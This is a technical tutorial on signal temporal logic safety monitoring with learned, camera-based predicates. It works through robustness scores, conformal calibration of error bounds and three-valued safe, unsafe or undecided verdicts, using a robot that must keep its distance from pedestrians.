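# Signal temporal logic with safety margins for learned predicates

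## Why yes-or-no safety verdicts are fragile when predicates are learned

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time. A typical requirement is that a robot always stay at least one metre from the nearest person, or that a voltage settle within a fixed time after a trigger. A signal is the record of such a quantity over time. A monitor is a program that checks whether a signal satisfies an STL formula. In the basic, Boolean form of the logic, the answer is only true or false.

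Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004, with simulated analogue systems in mind. Designers of digital circuits already had mature formal tools, while validation of analogue circuits relied on simulation and ad hoc scripts. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* explains that STL adds numerical predicates to metric temporal logic, an older logic of deadlines and durations. A predicate is a basic yes-or-no statement about one moment, such as "the absolute value of x is below 6". In their setting a simulator supplies x, so the monitor checks the predicate against x itself.

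A robot that sees through a camera has no such number, so somebody has to train a detector or handcraft a feature extractor before a formula can mention "near the obstacle" or "holding the object". The formula is still exact, but its inputs are now estimates, and *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists brittleness and calibration errors among the problems these extra modules introduce.

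### From camera image to verdict

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which every step is visible. A simulated robot crosses a junction towards a goal while three pedestrians converge on it, and the safe distance is 1.0 m. The monitor receives overhead images of 64 by 64 pixels instead of the robot's and pedestrians' positions. Some of the images are degraded by fog, compression or noise.

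An encoder, here a neural network that looks at the last four frames, compresses the images into a latent state, a vector of 128 numbers. None of these numbers carries a label such as "distance". A further trained layer therefore turns the latent state into estimates of seven safety quantities, clearance among them. Each estimate is the value of a predicate function, a real-valued function that is at least zero exactly when its predicate is true. For clearance the natural choice is

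h = clearance − 1.0 m,

and Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-VLA*, write obstacle avoidance in just this form, as distance minus a required minimum. A temporal formula then combines the values of h from several moments, and the verdict comes out at the end.

The last two links are plain logic and arithmetic and add no error of their own. Everything that goes wrong goes wrong earlier, between the world and the number that stands for h. The grounding error is the difference between the learned value of a predicate function and its true value in the world:

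grounding error = learned h − true h.

For a rule about keeping clear of people, a positive grounding error is the dangerous kind because the person is closer than the learned value indicates. Hoxha and colleagues can compute the error during training and calibration, when they have access to the simulator's full state. Once the robot is in use, only the learned value is available.

### The operators

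Six operators are enough for everything that follows. The letters φ and ψ stand for any formulas, including single predicates, and [a,b] is a time window measured from the current step t.

| In words | In symbols | True at step t when |
|---|---|---|
| not | ¬φ | φ is false at t |
| and | φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at t |
| or | φ ∨ ψ | at least one of φ and ψ is true at t |
| always | G[a,b] φ, also □ | φ is true at every step from t+a to t+b |
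| eventually | F[a,b] φ, also ◇ | φ is true at one or more steps from t+a to t+b |
| until | φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some step t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ is true at every step from t up to but not including t′ |

Only "not", "and" and "until" are necessary. Wang and colleagues derive the rest: φ ∨ ψ is ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), "eventually φ" is "true until φ", and "always φ" is "not eventually not φ". Definitions of "until" differ slightly at the boundaries (in Maler and Ničković's version, φ need not hold at t itself), but this rarely matters in practice. A more important difference is that Hoxha and colleagues use past-time operators, which cover a window before the current time instead of after it, because a monitor on a moving robot has a record of the past but would have to predict the future.

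Operators can nest, so we can write "the robot keeps its distance until it reaches the far kerb, which it does within 20 steps" as a single formula: (clearance − 1.0 ≥ 0) U[0,20] (at kerb).

### One bad reading

For example, a robot might have estimated clearances of 3.0, 2.1, 1.4, 1.9 and 2.6 m over five steps, under the rule "always at least 1.0 m". Evaluated at the first step, the rule is G[0,4](clearance − 1.0 ≥ 0). The predicate function, clearance − 1.0, takes the values 2.0, 1.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6. All five are positive, so the verdict is true.

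Suppose the third estimate was 0.5 m too high. The robot actually passed 0.9 m from somebody, so the true value of h at that step was −0.1 and the correct verdict is false, but the monitor returned true. The same error at any other step would not have made the verdict wrong. The fourth clearance, for instance, would have been 1.4 m instead of 1.9 m, which still satisfies the rule. Whether an error matters therefore depends on how close the signal was to the threshold when the error occurred. A Boolean verdict omits that information, so a robot that stayed 10 m from everyone gets the same "true" as this one.

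One wrong estimate can change the verdict on an "always" rule, which a single step can break, or on an "eventually" rule, which a single step can satisfy. With the same five estimates, the rule "eventually at least 2.8 m" holds only because of the first reading. If that reading is 0.5 m too high, the true clearance at that step was 2.5 m, and the rule was never met because no other step reaches 2.8 m.

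Yes-or-no verdicts are also fragile without neural networks. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) compared two signals that both obey the rule "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units". One obeys it by a wide margin, but the other obeys it so narrowly that a small bounded noise can make it fail. They proposed keeping a number alongside the truth value to measure how much disturbance the signal can take before the verdict changes. In the running example, this robustness value is 0.4 m, the smallest of the five values of h.

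Learned predicates make such narrow margins more common, because their values often fall in a small range and their errors are hard to see. Kapoor and colleagues define a predicate as true when the encoder's vector for the current image lies close enough to its vector for a reference image. In their worked example, the reference image shows a gripper that has not yet grasped an object, the cut-off distance is 0.409, and the rule is that the object must always remain ungrasped. Over four frames the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last frame correctly breaks the rule, since the gripper has closed on the object by then, but it does so by less than 0.02, and the frame before it passed by only 0.006. An encoder error of a few hundredths, in a unit with no physical meaning, would have hidden the grasp or flagged it a frame early.

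Kapoor and colleagues tested learned rules for reaching a goal and avoiding a region on a simulated car whose true position was known. The learned rules agreed with rules on the real state in over 96% of cases, but their F1 scores (a combined measure of missed events and false alarms) were between 0.80 and 0.85. When the event of interest is rare, a monitor can agree with the truth nearly all the time and still get a fair share of the events wrong. For the rule "reach A, then reach B", their monitor was right in every episode, presumably because a visit to a goal lasts many frames and a few misread ones do no damage. An "always" rule is more fragile because a single misread step can change its verdict. If 4% of single-step readings were wrong, independently of each other, about 18% of five-step windows would contain at least one wrong reading.

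A learned world model predicts how a scene will develop under given actions. Checking safety against one raises this problem twice, because both the predicates and the predicted future are learned. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, warn that a certificate about the latent state does not automatically hold for the true system. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adds that errors in the world model carry over into any safety value that a second network learns from its predictions.

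In *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026) had a robot arm carry a can under the rule "always keep the can upright", evaluated on states that a world model predicted. Steering by that rule cut violations from 84% to 4% of 50 runs, in a task where the model's predictions were accurate over the planning horizon. But the predicate leaves little room for error. It requires the can's alignment with the vertical, which is 1 when the can is perfectly upright, to exceed the cosine of 5 degrees, or about 0.996. An error of 0.004 in the alignment can turn a violation into a pass.

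### How close is too close, and how wrong is the reading

In the running example, the 1.0 m threshold defines the rule, and 0.5 m is how far the robot's estimates can exceed the true clearance. A cautious monitor therefore adds a 0.5 m margin to the threshold and returns "safe" only when the estimated clearance is at least 1.5 m.

Thresholds and margins are easy to confuse because a threshold of 1.0 m with a margin of 0.5 m produces the same test on the estimate as a threshold of 1.5 m with no margin. They change for different reasons. A better camera can justify a smaller margin, but the distance at which a robot endangers a pedestrian stays the same. Moving the robot from a warehouse to a hospital ward may require a higher threshold, even though the camera is no worse. They also need different evidence. A threshold depends on a judgement about which encounters are too close, which can come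 from a regulator, an engineer or a set of labelled examples. A margin depends on measurements of the error in the estimates.

Combining the two into one tuned number also makes the record ambiguous. A true clearance of 1.2 m satisfies a 1.0 m rule, even if the monitor could not confirm it at the time, but violates a 1.5 m rule. An operator who kept only the combined number cannot tell afterwards which of these happened.

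### Calibrating on held-out errors

An engineer could choose a figure like 0.5 m by taking the worst error seen so far, but the next error may be worse. Conformal calibration instead uses a rule based on the ranks of observed errors, and it requires almost no assumptions about the network. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains the method for autonomous systems.

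1. Collect n cases that played no part in training and for which the true clearance is available.
2. For each case, compute the error: estimated clearance minus true clearance.
3. Choose α, the acceptable chance that a new error exceeds the bound.
4. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the bound is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.5 m, a new estimate will be more than 0.5 m too high with probability at most 10%.

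The guarantee follows from a counting argument. Adding the new error to the 99 old ones makes 100. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old, its error is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it falls among the lowest 90 with probability 90/100. The n+1 counts the n old errors plus the new one. The argument doesn't depend on any property of the encoder. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the guarantee holds even for an extremely poor model. A poor model does, however, produce a larger bound.

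The bound is also not overly conservative. When ties have probability zero, the chance that the new error stays within it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), or 91% here. However, if the rank is larger than n, no held-out error has that rank and the bound is infinite. To avoid that, n must be at least (1−α)/α, which is 9 cases for α = 0.1 and 999 for α = 0.001.

The phrase "nothing distinguishes the new case from the old" expresses the assumption of exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of all n+1 errors stays the same under any reordering. This condition is somewhat weaker than requiring independent draws from one fixed distribution. Successive frames of one video generally do not satisfy it, since an error in a distance estimate will probably recur a tenth of a second later. Hoxha and colleagues therefore assume exchangeability between whole episodes, not between frames. Calibrating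 a robot in summer and deploying it in snow also breaks the assumption, and the calculation does not reveal this.

The probability is also "marginal (averaged)" over both the calibration cases and the new case, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) puts it. An engineer has only one calibration set, and the coverage it achieves may be above or below the average. For continuous errors, Lindemann and colleagues report that this coverage follows a beta distribution. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, it centres on 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, which falls to about 1 with 999 cases. Coverage can also vary with the conditions of the new case, so a bound that holds 90% of the time overall may hold 97% of the time by day and far less often at dusk.

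Lindemann and colleagues also give an example in which the task sets the threshold and sensor error determines the margin. A robot must come within 0.6 units of two places with probability at least 95%, but it knows their positions only from noisy sensors. Calibration on past readings gives a bound C on the larger of the two sensor errors. To leave a margin of C, the planner has to bring the robot within 0.6 − C of the sensed positions. By the triangle inequality, the robot then comes within 0.6 of the true positions whenever the errors stay within the bound. In 500 repetitions each with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration cases, the errors stayed within the bound 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of the time, about as close to 95% as random variation allows.

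In that example, C covers both readings at once because each calibration score is the larger of two errors. The 0.5 m in the running example covers only one reading, but the rule "always at least 1.0 m" depends on five. The chance that all five errors stay below 0.5 m can be well under 90%, so a margin for a whole formula needs a different score.

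## How signal temporal logic measures the distance to violation

The robustness value of 0.4 m in the running example is also the distance the recorded clearances would have to move before the verdict changed. Fainekos and Pappas start from this geometric distance and then show that a simple calculation gives a conservative estimate of it.

### The robustness degree

Measuring the distance to violation first requires a distance between two signals, here the largest gap between them at any single moment, known as the sup metric. Suppose one robot's clearances are 3.0, 2.1, 1.4, 1.9 and 2.6 m and another's are 2.8, 2.1, 1.1, 2.0 and 2.6 m. The gaps are 0.2, 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 m, so the two signals are 0.3 m apart.

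A formula divides all possible signals into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. A signal's robustness degree is its distance to the other set, positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For the first robot's signal and the rule "always at least 1.0 m", the smallest change that breaks the rule is lowering the third clearance from 1.4 m to just below 1.0 m, so the degree is 0.4 m. Every signal that stays less than 0.4 m away from this one at all five steps also satisfies the rule. These signals form a tube around the original, and the degree is the radius of the widest tube in which every signal satisfies the rule.

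The metric takes the largest gap rather than the sum of the gaps, so all five readings can be wrong by almost 0.4 m at once without changing the verdict. This suits a camera that may misjudge every frame. However, the metric compares values at the same moment, so it does not directly allow for events that happen early or late (a later section covers robustness to time shifts).

The degree is easy to define but hard to compute. Fainekos and Pappas compute it for a two-step signal and the rule "x lies between 1 and 2 until it lies between 0 and 1". The signal 1.7, 1.3 violates the rule, and the smallest change that would satisfy it is to lower the second value to just below 1, so the degree is −0.3. To find it, they list every combination of true and false predicate values across the steps that satisfies the formula. With two predicates and 20 steps, there are about a trillion combinations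 to check.

### The robustness value

Computing the robustness value does not require this search. The computation starts from the predicate functions and works outwards through the formula, one operator at a time. In the table, ρ(φ, t) is the robustness value of φ at step t.

| Formula | Robustness value at step t |
|---|---|
| predicate h ≥ 0 | h at t |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
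| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each t′ from t+a to t+b, take the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the smallest ρ(φ, t″) with t ≤ t″ < t′; then take the largest result |

The rules for combining margins follow Boolean logic. An "and" needs both parts to hold, so its margin is the smaller of the two, while an "or" needs only one, so its margin is the larger. "Always" is an "and" over time, and "eventually" is an "or" over time.

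In the running example, the values of h are 2.0, 1.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6, and "always" takes the minimum, 0.4. A second rule, "eventually at least 2.8 m", has the predicate function clearance − 2.8. Its values are 0.2, −0.7, −1.4, −0.9 and −0.2, and "eventually" takes the maximum, 0.2. The conjunction of the two rules takes the smaller result, 0.2 m. The first reading, where the robot was 0.2 m farther away than the second rule requires, now determines the score, instead of the third, where the robot came closest to somebody.

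As an example of "until", let p be the robot's distance past the far kerb in metres, with values −3.0, −2.0, −0.8, 0.3 and 1.2 over the same five steps. To evaluate the rule "keep at least 1.0 m away until past the kerb", written (h ≥ 0) U[0,4] (p ≥ 0), we take each possible arrival step t′ in turn.

| Arrival step t′ | p at t′ | Smallest h before t′ | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | no earlier step (+∞) | −3.0 |
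| 1 | −2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The value of the formula is 0.4, the largest entry in the last column. The robot first passes the kerb at step 3, but step 4 gives a larger value because the robot is well past the kerb by then.

*ScanSTL* (Alcan, 2026) gives the same rules for sampled signals, except that its "until" also requires φ to hold at the arrival step. When a recording ends before a window begins, it scores "eventually" as −∞ and "always" as +∞. These scores are logically consistent but can mislead in practice, because a safety rule evaluated on no data gets a score of +∞. A monitor should first check that the recording covers the window.

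A positive robustness value means that the formula holds, and a negative one means that it fails. A formula with value 0 may either hold or fail. If h is exactly 0, the predicate h ≥ 0 is true and its negation is false, yet both score 0. Fainekos and Pappas attribute this to the use of distances, since a point on the edge of a region is at distance zero whether or not the edge belongs to the region. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) also treats 0 as inconclusive, and describes the minimum-and-maximum rules as the ones most used in testing and monitoring.

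### Why errors do not build up

For learned predicates, the most useful property of these rules is that they limit the error in robustness. If the learned and true values of every predicate function differ by at most e at every step, then the learned and true robustness values of the whole formula also differ by at most e. This follows by induction, because the claim holds for single predicates and each operator preserves it.

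- For a predicate, the robustness value is the predicate function itself, so the claim is the assumption.
- For "not", |(−a) − (−b)| = |a − b|, so a change of sign leaves the difference as it was.
- For "and" and "always", let a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ be the learned and true values of the parts, with |aᵢ − bᵢ| ≤ e for each i, and let bⱼ be the smallest of the b's. Then min a ≤ aⱼ ≤ bⱼ + e = min b + e. Exchanging the a's and b's gives min b ≤ min a + e.
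- For "or" and "eventually", the same argument works with the maximum.
- "Until" is a maximum of minimums, and both preserve the bound.

*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of induction to show that the robustness value of a continuous signal changes at a bounded rate as the signal changes.

The error bound does not depend on the length of the window or the depth of nesting. The distance computed for a rule over 1,000 steps with five nested operators is still wrong by at most e, whereas a sum of 1,000 readings could be wrong by 1,000e. But e must bound the errors in all of the formula's readings simultaneously.

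If the learned value is 0.4 m and e is 0.3 m, the true value is at least 0.1 m, so the rule holds. If e is 0.5 m, the true value could be as low as −0.1 m, as it was in the running example. The next section gives such cases a third verdict.

A one-sided bound on the error in learned predicate values is often enough. If a formula contains no "not", raising a predicate value can never lower the robustness value. So if no learned value is more than e too high, the robustness value is not more than e too high either, however far too low the learned values are. Each "not" reverses which direction of error can make the robustness value too high for everything beneath it. Fainekos and Pappas show that engineers can push every "not" down to the predicates without changing the robustness value, which makes it easy to see which direction matters for each predicate.

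The induction does not depend on what the predicate functions represent. They can be distances, probabilities or the raw outputs of a network, provided that their errors have known bounds.

### How the value relates to the degree

The link to geometry does depend on what the predicate functions mean. Fainekos and Pappas take each one to be a signed distance: the distance from the current state to the edge of the region where the predicate holds, positive inside the region and negative outside. They then prove that

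|robustness value| ≤ |robustness degree|.

The induction above gives a short proof. When the state moves, its signed distance to an edge changes by no more than the distance moved. If a second signal stays within e of the first, no predicate value changes by more than e, so the robustness value doesn't either. Suppose the first signal scored 0.4 and e is smaller than 0.4. The second signal then still has a positive score and satisfies the formula. No violating signal is closer than 0.4, so the degree is at least 0.4. The same argument applies to negative scores.

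The value can be much smaller than the degree. For example, the formula "x is at least 0, or x is below 0" is true for every x, so no signal violates it and the degree is infinite. Its two parts have the values x and −x, and the formula's value is the larger of these, |x|. This is 0.1 at x = 0.1 and 0 at x = 0.

The value can also be smaller than the distance to violation when the formula is not trivial. Fainekos and Pappas give the example "at every moment, x lies between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1", for a signal that stays at 0. Zero lies 1 unit from the nearest end of each interval, so the value is 1. But x has to leave both intervals to violate the formula, which means moving 2 units. Writing the same requirement as "x always lies between −2 and 2" would give a value of 2.

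"Until" can produce the same effect. In the paper's two-step example, the signal 1, 0.5 has a degree of 0.5, but the recursive rules give it 0 because the first reading is on the border between the two intervals. The formula holds on both sides of that border, but the calculation treats each predicate separately, so it doesn't account for this.

Fainekos and Pappas prove that the value equals the degree when the signal satisfies a formula that uses only "and" and "always", with any "not" applied directly to predicates. Many safety rules have this form, including "always at least 1.0 m". When the two differ, the value understates the degree, so a low value may come from the wording of the formula rather than a near violation.

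Jakšić, Bartocci and colleagues (2018), in *An Algebraic Framework for Runtime Verification*, remove the dependence on wording. They translate the formula into an automaton, a network of states and transitions that accepts exactly the signals satisfying the formula. Each transition gets a weight equal to the distance between the current reading and the nearest reading that would permit it. The value of a path is the largest weight along it, and the smallest value among accepted paths is the distance to satisfaction. Running the same procedure on the negated formula gives the distance to violation. No signal can violate "x is at least 0, or x is below 0", so the negated automaton has no accepted path and the distance is infinite. Alcan notes that such automata can grow exponentially with the formula.

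With learned predicates, the exact degree is not always the better measure. Suppose two separately trained outputs of a network estimate "x is at least 0" and "x is below 0". Both can be wrong in the same frame, so the monitor can find that neither holds, which is impossible for a real x. If the outputs are 0.1 and −0.1, an error of just over 0.1 in the first is enough to make both negative. The score of |x| therefore describes this monitor correctly, unlike the infinite degree.

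### Units and slope

Multiplying a predicate function by 10 multiplies the score by 10 but leaves the verdicts unchanged, because the sign stays the same. The robot that cleared its limit by 0.4 m also cleared it by 4 decimetres, and the larger number does not mean it was safer. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with an error in the same units.

The same problem is less obvious when the predicate function is curved. Squared distance minus 1 is at least zero exactly where distance minus 1 is, and programmers often prefer it because it avoids a square root. At a distance of 3 m, the squared version equals 8. If the robot's position is wrong by 0.1 m there, the squared version can change by 0.61, while the distance version changes by at most 0.1.

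A predicate function has slope bound, or Lipschitz constant, L if moving the state by any amount changes the function by at most L times that amount. If L is the largest slope bound among the predicates, a state error of e changes each predicate value by at most L·e, and by the induction it changes the robustness value by at most L·e too. A positive robustness value r therefore guarantees that the formula still holds under any state error smaller than r/L. Distance minus 1 has L = 1. The squared version has no slope bound over all space, but L = 10 suffices within 5 m of the obstacle. A robustness value of 8 there guarantees a tolerance of only 0.8 m, although the robot is 2 m from the limit.

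A state error can also grow over time. Das and colleagues consider a system in which a bounded disturbance acts on the rate of change of the state, like a steady crosswind on a drone. They bound how far the disturbance can push the trajectory by each moment, then multiply the largest such deviation by a slope bound. The product is an upper bound on how much the disturbance can reduce the robustness value.

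For a neural network, a slope bound is often very large or unknown. Calibration on held-out errors, described in the previous section, avoids this problem by measuring the error in the predicate value directly. A later section discusses whether a network's score behaves like a distance.

Units cause a different difficulty when one formula mixes several quantities. Suppose the robot must stay at least 1.0 m away and never exceed 1.5 m/s. Its closest approach is 1.4 m and its top speed is 1.2 m/s, so the two clauses score 0.4 m and 0.3 m/s. The minimum is 0.3, which makes speed the weak point. If the speed is expressed in kilometres per hour, the second clause scores 1.08, so the minimum becomes 0.4 and clearance becomes the weak point, even though the robot's behaviour is the same.

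Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give a similar case. A robot's position (0 to 10) must exceed 5, and its battery level (0 to 100) must exceed 30. The combined score at position 6 is 1 for every whole-number battery level from 31 to 100. They recommend rescaling each quantity by its range.

That makes the scores comparable as fractions of a range, but it ignores how accurately the robot knows each quantity. Dividing each predicate function by its own error bound makes more sense for a safety margin. If the clearance estimate can be 0.5 m too high and the speed estimate can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the two clauses score 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and 0.3/0.1 = 3. The induction then applies with e = 1 for every predicate. The combined score of 0.8 is below 1, so the error in the clearance estimate could reverse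 the verdict.

### Only the worst moment counts

A robot whose values of h are 2.0, 1.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6 gets the same score as one whose values are 0.4 at all five steps. This is reasonable for judging whether a trajectory satisfies the rule, since either robot breaks it if a reading of 0.4 is 0.5 m too high. But it makes the first trajectory harder for a planner to improve, because small changes at the other four steps don't affect the score.

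The problem is worse for a robot that replans as it moves. If it has already passed somebody with 0.4 m to spare, every future path that does no worse gets a score of 0.4, so the planner can't use the score to choose among them. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) defines a "robustness-to-go" that depends only on the remaining path and the part of the formula still to be met. In the paper's simulations, controllers that used it performed better than those that used the ordinary score.

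Mehdipour and colleagues replace the minimum and maximum with averages. They first rescale the predicate values ηᵢ to lie between −1 and 1. For "and" and "always" over N values, the score is

- (∏(1 + ηᵢ))^(1/N) − 1 if all the values are positive;
- the sum of the negative values divided by N otherwise.

The formulas for "or" and "eventually" mirror those for "and" and "always". If any values are positive, the score is the sum of the positive values divided by N. If none are, it is 1 − (∏(1 − ηᵢ))^(1/N). Every step now affects the score of an "always" rule that holds. If clearance ranges from 0 to 10 m, the five values in the running example become 0.20, 0.11, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, and the averaged score is 0.119, compared with only 0.04 for the robot with 0.4 m to spare at every step.

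Mehdipour and colleagues prove that the averaged score always has the same sign as the ordinary one, so it gives the same verdicts. For "and" and "always", a disturbance smaller than the score can change the verdict, although they describe a positive score as a margin within which no disturbance can do so. In one of their examples, two clauses with values of 0.2 and 1 get a combined score of 0.55. Lowering both values by 0.3 makes the first negative, so the formula fails.

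The averaged score can also jump. If the robot's closest approach is 1 cm outside the limit instead of 40 cm, and the other four readings are unchanged, the score is 0.110. At 1 cm inside the limit, it is −0.0002. A 2 cm error can therefore change the score by about 0.11, so the induction does not hold for the averaged score.

For "eventually", averaging gives a cautious margin, because the mean of the positive values cannot exceed the largest of them. Mehdipour and colleagues compare a signal that passes the threshold by 0.1 at only the first of four steps with one that passes it by 0.1 at all four. A disturbance larger than 0.1 at the first step alone would make only the first signal violate the rule. The second signal is therefore more robust to isolated glitches, but a sensor that reads more than 0.1 too high in every frame would hide a violation in both.

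### Smooth approximations

The kinks in the minimum and maximum are a second problem for optimisation. Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, explain that planners can maximise the exact score with mixed-integer programming when the system and predicates are linear, but that the computation grows exponentially with the number of predicates and time steps. Smooth approximations allow much faster gradient methods, which adjust the controls in small steps that raise the score but may stop at a plan that is only locally optimal.

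The approximations come in two kinds. The log-sum-exp minimum of m numbers is

−(1/k) · log(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₘ)),

where k > 0 sets the sharpness and log is the natural logarithm. It lies below the true minimum by at most log(m)/k. The matching maximum, (1/k) · log(e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₘ)), lies above the true maximum by at most the same amount. The other kind is a weighted average that gives the smallest numbers the most weight for a minimum, and the largest numbers the most weight for a maximum. The weighted minimum is

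(a₁·e^(−k·a₁) + … + aₘ·e^(−k·aₘ)) / (e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₘ)).

This average can only overestimate the minimum, because an average is never below the smallest number. With the numbers in descending order, its error is at most (a₁ − aₘ) / (1 + e^(k·(aₘ₋₁ − aₘ))/(m − 1)). The weighted maximum can only underestimate the true maximum, and the exponent in its error bound uses the gap between the two largest numbers, a₁ − a₂.

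In the running example, the exact minimum is 0.4. With k = 10, the log-sum-exp minimum is 0.399 and the weighted minimum is 0.404. With k = 2, they are 0.12 and 0.70. The weighted minimum's overestimate is dangerous because it can hide a violation. If the third value of h is really −0.1, so that the robot has broken the rule, the weighted minimum with k = 2 is still +0.16.

What can be proved from a smooth score therefore depends on whether each of its parts errs high or low. Welikala and colleagues analyze all four combinations for formulas in which "not" applies only to predicates.

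| Minimum | Maximum | A positive score proves that the formula holds | A negative score proves that it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | exact | yes | yes |
| log-sum-exp | log-sum-exp | no | no |
| log-sum-exp | weighted average | yes | no |
| weighted average | log-sum-exp | no | yes |
| weighted average | weighted average | no | no |

In the third row both parts err downwards, so the score never exceeds the exact one. A safety engineer can therefore compare a positive score directly with an error bound, though the comparison is somewhat more cautious than with the exact score. The fourth row suits a tester searching for violations who wants every reported failure to be real. For the second row, the engineer can subtract the largest possible overstatement, which is log(m)/k for each nested maximum, and rely on the remainder. All the errors shrink towards zero as k grows, but the score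 then regains the sharp corners that smoothing was meant to remove. The effect of k also depends on units, since switching from metres to decimetres is equivalent to making k ten times larger.

Planners can use different scores for different tasks. Alcan's program differentiates the exact score directly, which works except at the kinks. For planning, he had an optimiser maximise a log-sum-exp minimum, with k = 10, over the exact scores of five clauses. The clauses required a simulated robot dog to escort a person to safety, visit two places, stay out of a forbidden region and return to its dock. He accepted a plan only after confirming that it satisfied the exact rules.

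With five clauses and k = 10, the smoothed minimum can be too low by up to log(5)/10 ≈ 0.16. In a separate run where the robot replanned as it went, its path had an exact score of 0.091 m. With that error, the smoothed score could have been negative even though the mission succeeded.

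## Turning an error bound into a safe, unsafe or undecided verdict

In the running example, the learned robustness value for "always at least 1.0 m" is 0.4 m. The previous section showed that if every learned predicate value is within e of the truth, the true robustness value is within e of the learned value r. This leaves three possible verdicts: safe, unsafe or undecided.

| Learned robustness value r | True robustness value | Verdict |
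|---|---|---|
| r ≥ e | at least 0 | safe: the formula holds |
| r < −e | below 0 | unsafe: the formula fails |
| −e ≤ r < e | may be on either side of 0 | undecided |

The learned value of 0.4 m therefore gives a safe verdict when the error bound e is 0.3 m and an undecided verdict when e is 0.5 m.

The undecided band is 2e wide. With e = 0.5 m, the closest estimated approach must be at least 1.5 m for a safe verdict and below 0.5 m for an unsafe one. A robot that always passes people at an estimated 1.2 m would never get a definite verdict with this camera.

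Overestimates and underestimates can have different error bounds. Suppose a conservative detector overestimates clearance by at most 0.5 m but can underestimate it by up to 2 m. A safe verdict still requires r ≥ 0.5, but an unsafe verdict now requires r < −2. Estimated clearance is never negative, so r is never below −1 and this monitor can never return "unsafe".

If a formula has no "not" and its predicates have the form h ≥ 0, r = e is enough for a safe verdict. If the formula contains "not", r should be strictly greater than e, because a value of 0 is then inconclusive.

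Visconti, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals*, prove the same result for a logic that adds spatial operators to STL. They show in their "Metric Lemma" that if two signals are less than δ apart, so are their robustness values at every time and location. Hoxha and colleagues rely on the same property for images. They calibrate one bound for a fixed set of temporal building blocks, and that bound covers every formula their monitor can assemble from those blocks.

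A calibrated bound holds only with some probability, so a verdict based on it can be wrong. If all the errors in an episode stay within e with probability 90%, the chance that the episode breaks the rule and the monitor still returns "safe" is at most 10%. That 10% is a share of all episodes, so the error rate among safe verdicts can be higher. If the monitor returns "safe" for 20 episodes in 100 and the bound fails in 10, all 10 failures could be among those 20, and up to half of the safe verdicts could be wrong.

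### Tightening the formula instead

An engineer can reach the same verdicts by changing the formula and leaving the scores alone. The first step is to remove every "not". Sadraddini and Belta (2015), in *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control*, give the rules for moving each one inwards:

- ¬(φ ∧ ψ) becomes ¬φ ∨ ¬ψ, and ¬(φ ∨ ψ) becomes ¬φ ∧ ¬ψ.
- ¬G φ becomes F ¬φ, and ¬F φ becomes G ¬φ, with the same time window.
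- ¬(φ U ψ) becomes a "release" formula, which they build from "always" and "until".
- When "not" reaches a predicate h ≥ 0, the sign of its function changes, giving −h ≥ 0. (This differs from the strict negation only at h = 0.)

The score of the rewritten formula uses only minimums and maximums of the predicate functions. Since min(a − e, b − e) = min(a, b) − e, and the same holds for max, subtracting e from every predicate function lowers the score by exactly e. The tightened formula therefore has a non-negative score exactly when the original has a score of at least e.

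For the running example with e = 0.5 m, the tightened rule is "always at least 1.5 m". The third estimate, 1.4 m, violates it, so the monitor cannot return "safe". Loosening the original rule by e gives "always at least 0.5 m", which all five estimates satisfy, so the monitor cannot return "unsafe" either. An ordinary yes-or-no monitor can produce all three verdicts if it runs twice, once with each rule. The verdict is safe if the estimates satisfy the tightened rule, unsafe if they violate the loosened rule, and undecided otherwise.

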